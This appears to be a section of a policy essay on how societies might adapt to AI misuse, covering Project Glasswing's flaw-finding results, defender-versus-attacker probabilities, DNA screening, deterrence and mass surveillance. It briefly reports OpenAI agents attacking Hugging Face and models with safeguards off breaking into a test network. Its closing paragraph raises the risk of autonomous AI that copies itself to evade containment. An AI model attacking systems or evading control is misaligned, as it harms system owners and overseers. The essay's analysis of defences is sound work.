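*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out what people could do during the buffer. Adaptation here means reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which systems exist and who has them. The paper's example of such harm is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to get into its files.

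- **Avoidance** makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company can hide its staff's contact details, and the state can threaten punishment.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to spot such emails and let very few of them open the most sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards. The company can keep some misleading documents on its servers, so that a thief can't trust what he has stolen.

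Expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from a success. Halving all three would cut the harm to an eighth, so several measures that are each only moderately effective can greatly reduce harm together. Bernardi and colleagues offer their measures as ideas and don't claim that each would work. They also note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

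### Finding software flaws in 2026

The best-documented use of a buffer involves AI that finds flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

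Some evidence on the programme comes from outside Anthropic. The Romanian news agency Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a post about a paper comparing 13 large American firms in the programme with 267 Chinese technology firms, which couldn't join. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from the comparison. When the paper compared them with 26 large firms from outside China, the increase was about 40%. The smaller figure is probably the better guide, because those 26 firms are more like the 13. Neither figure measures how many attacks the programme prevented.

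Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in it. By 22 May, outside security firms had checked 1,900 of these and maintainers had made 97 fixes, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). If those checks took three months, checking the whole list at the same pace would take about three years, and open models are only about half a year behind.

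Anthropic says few flaws had been fixed partly because it had sent many of the reports recently. Some maintainers had also asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The model's severity ratings were an unreliable guide to which flaws to fix first. Of eight flaws in published advisories that the model had rated critical, only one kept that rating after people reviewed it, because the danger often depends on how people set up the software, which is hard to tell from the code.

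Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. Anthropic's business customers used a generally available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So the shortage seems to be of people with the time and authority to change the code. A government or a large software company could reduce that shortage fairly cheaply by paying open-source maintainers.

The buffer lasted longer for some skills than for others. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the open model Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on one browser test after four months, but trailed by six to seven months on the broader index that Barry uses.

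Later tests by the evaluation company Vals, reported by WIRED and relayed by Mediafax, suggest that little of the gap remained in simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder of the two networks, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. The buffer therefore lasted about four months for one skill and probably six months or more for many others.

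A few outsiders also got into Mythos Preview, despite its restricted access, on the day Anthropic announced it, and models that anyone could use were already finding some new flaws. The founder of the security company Intruder argues in TechRadar's *Navigating the 'new normal'* that restricting Mythos is therefore "not a practical safeguard". That seems overstated, because Mythos Preview was far better at building attacks than Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's tests. It turned known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks in 181 of 250 trials, while Opus 4.6 did so in two. Anthropic ran these tests itself and removed some of the browser's defences, but those limitations are unlikely to account for such a large difference.

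Attacks also increased during the same months. According to the newsletter *Examine Your Assumptions*, Google counted an average of eight attacks a month in 2025 that exploited a flaw before a fix existed. The average rose to eleven in 2026, with 22 attacks in August. The counts don't show how many of these attacks involved AI. The newsletter also reports that one group of attackers exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's software within four days of its disclosure, so an organisation that installs fixes once a month would have been too late.

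### Does the stronger AI win?

Because the leading laboratories will usually have better models than any small group, responsible organisations could keep using the strongest AI indefinitely to protect everyone from weaker AI. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments encourage this, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes a "digital immune system" made of AI models that learn what normal activity looks like and react to anything unusual. Such a system is well suited to defending against unknown attackers, because it only has to recognise the attack.

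The best models are getting better at finding ways into networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both models broke into it in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A company that tried such a model on its own network before attackers did could close the routes the model found.

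But a stronger model may miss flaws that a weaker one finds. The security firm Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 examine the same three pieces of open-source code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that 100 of the 121 possible flaws were each reported by only one model. Each model ran only once, so some of the disagreement may be chance. However, in August, two teams using different models found the same severe flaw in PHP, the language behind most websites, within days of each other. Models may agree more often on severe flaws.

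Suppose a program has n serious flaws, the defender finds and fixes each with probability d, the attacker finds each with probability a, and the two searches are independent. Then

chance that the attacker finds an open flaw = 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))ⁿ

Suppose a system has 20 flaws and an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each one. If a defender has a 50% chance of fixing each flaw, the attacker still has an 88% chance of finding at least one that remains. That falls to 33% if the defender's chance is 90%, and to 4% if it is 99%. Today's models are a long way from 99%. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of 21 known bugs when it had only the source code. No model recognised nine of the 21 from its training, and Mythos found five of those nine.

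Defenders can improve their odds by searching repeatedly and with several models. Echo's searches with all three models cost about $355 in total, which almost any software company could afford. Defenders can also use a model to check code before releasing it, leaving fewer flaws to find.

Defenders also need permission to use the strong models. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the safeguards on leading hosted models blocked Hugging Face's investigators. Anthropic now lets verified security professionals use its models without some of those safeguards. A small hospital with no security staff is unlikely to apply, so someone else would have to build the models' abilities into products it already uses.

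### Resilience and defensive acceleration

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour resilience over nonproliferation more strongly than Toner does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that keeping AI in a few hands would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power, and would leave everyone exposed if one of the few failed. They want most defences to be where attacks arrive. An AI that writes a marketing email can't easily detect whether it will be used for fraud, but an email filter can check the sender, the links and the pattern of messages.

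Nonproliferation is certainly demanding. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* lists what nuclear controls have required, including decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. It adds that these controls were somewhat enforceable only because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Their argument seems weakest when applied to small groups. Slow adoption protects people only if it slows attackers as much as defenders, and a gang can adopt a new tool without going through a procurement process. Software companies fared better than volunteers in the months after Mythos Preview, which suggests that the harm will fall on defenders who adapt slowly.

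Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes the danger of superintelligent AI more seriously but also distrusts central control. In 2023 he proposed "defensive acceleration", or speeding up the technologies that help people protect themselves. His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and more secure software and hardware. He prefers defences that don't require people to trust a powerful authority.

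An air filter works no matter who released a virus, so this approach works well against a group nobody has heard of. But it is hard to know in advance which technologies favour defence. A tool that finds software flaws, for example, helps whichever side uses it first. A defence that protects everyone, such as clean air in every school, may also attract too little private money, because each building's owner pays for it while much of the benefit goes to other people.

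### Guarding the physical steps

Someone who runs a model on their own hardware avoids any checks an AI company would make. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that detecting misuse for weapons of mass destruction "has gone out the window". But a group that wants to make a pathogen still has to obtain materials, and suppliers sell most of them.

DNA synthesis is the usual example. Companies that sell custom DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Toner includes such screening among the measures governments could expand during the buffer. Screening works whichever AI model a group has, and it forces a hidden group to deal with a company that can refuse the order and report it.

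Screening DNA orders leaves a gap if some suppliers don't do it, because a determined group would look for those suppliers. If 95% of suppliers screened their orders, the risk would therefore fall by less than 95%. Machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA create a similar gap unless their makers build screening into them. An unfamiliar design might also not match anything on the screening list. Screening is still one of the better measures against a small group, because it obstructs a step that AI advice can't replace. It doesn't protect against hacking or fraud, which have no such step.

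### Threatening an opponent nobody can find

Another proposal relies on threats between states. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by hacking it or, in the extreme, bombing its data centres. Each state would hold back because it expects this response. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

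Deterring a rival by threatening to attack its AI project depends on being able to locate the project. A data centre that draws a gigawatt is easy to find, and its owner has a great deal to lose. Two servers in a rented office offer no such target. If a group rents its chips, an attack on them would also hit the cloud company's other customers. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect the threat to work on terrorists, so they rely on nonproliferation instead.

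Bernardi and colleagues distinguish deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial. Punishment works on people who expect to be caught and care about the consequences. Bernardi and colleagues note that terrorist groups may fear retaliation less than states do. A sect that wants the world to end may not fear it at all. Denial means making an attack so difficult or so unlikely to succeed that it isn't worth trying, and it works even if nobody knows the group exists. Good defences therefore provide most of the deterrence available against small groups.

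States can still threaten to hold each other responsible for attacks that small groups launch from their territory. A government facing that threat would have more reason to look for hidden computing clusters within its borders. But investigators would first have to establish where an attack came from, and an attacker can rent servers in an uninvolved country.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom considers a much more drastic remedy in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He argues that if some technology let almost anyone destroy a city, governments could prevent such attacks only by stopping nearly every attacker in advance. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones. AI would continuously analyse the recordings and alert a human officer to anything suspicious, and the officer could send the police.

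Screening everyone is, in principle, the only remedy discussed here that would find a small hidden group before it attacked, but it would make a huge number of errors. Suppose one person in a million would attempt mass destruction, or about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people. A system that caught 99% of them and wrongly accused only 0.1% of everyone else would miss 80 attackers and accuse about 8 million innocent people. Only about one accusation in 1,000 would be correct. Officers could investigate further before arresting anyone, but they would have about 8 million people to investigate.

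AI misuse would also be harder to see than bomb-making. Someone directing a hacking agent looks the same on camera as someone doing office work, so the surveillance system would have to monitor everyone's computers as well. It would also need to cover every country, since a group could move to any country that refused to take part.

Bostrom acknowledges that whoever ran the system could use it to crush opposition. He says that his hypothesis gives only one reason in favour of surveillance, which people have to weigh against the reasons not to do it, and he doesn't claim that governments should build the panopticon now. He also discusses preparing such a system without turning it on, and warns that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to use it.

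Toner asks people who support limits on AI but don't want this kind of surveillance as a long-term solution to say so clearly, because some people in AI safety have argued for it. Demand for such surveillance would probably grow after a catastrophe, which is a good reason to strengthen less intrusive defences first.

### Which harms defence can keep up with

Defence has the best chance against many small attacks, because defenders can learn from the first few. Most fraud is like this. A bank that recognises a new trick can block it for all its customers, and can often stop or reverse a payment. At one bank in Anthropic's programme, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. No single attempt at fraud can bring down a society, but AI will probably still increase the total amount of fraud because it makes each attempt so cheap.

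Defence also looks promising for well-maintained software, because a program has a finite number of flaws and a billion computers can install a fix within days. The main danger is during the transition, because models are now finding old flaws faster than people can repair them. Systems that nobody updates are harder to protect. Hospitals and factories often have equipment that is expensive to replace and can't be switched off for repairs, so its owners have to isolate it from the internet and practise working without it. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid. Such preparations could keep a successful intrusion from becoming a disaster.

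Engineered pandemics are much harder to keep up with. An outbreak that starts with 100 infections and doubles every five days passes 100 million after 100 days. The first authorised COVID-19 vaccine came about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, far faster than any earlier vaccine. AI might speed up the design, but people would still have to test and manufacture the vaccine and deliver billions of doses.

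Defences already in place are therefore worth more. If each infected person would normally infect three others, and masks and cleaner air each halved transmission, the average would fall to 0.75 and the outbreak would shrink. Neither measure requires knowing what the pathogen is. Toner, who says she is no expert in biosecurity, suggests that governments might, for example, stockpile protective equipment and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. But such defences take years to build up, and a group with a good enough model might be able to attack sooner.

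Adaptation is least reassuring as a defence against autonomous AI that its owners can't control. Toner says that her argument doesn't cover this danger. Societies have long dealt with criminals who get better tools, but they have never had to contain machines more capable than the people trying to contain them. Defenders can learn from their failures only if they survive them, and they might not get a second chance against a system that could copy itself and plan around them.
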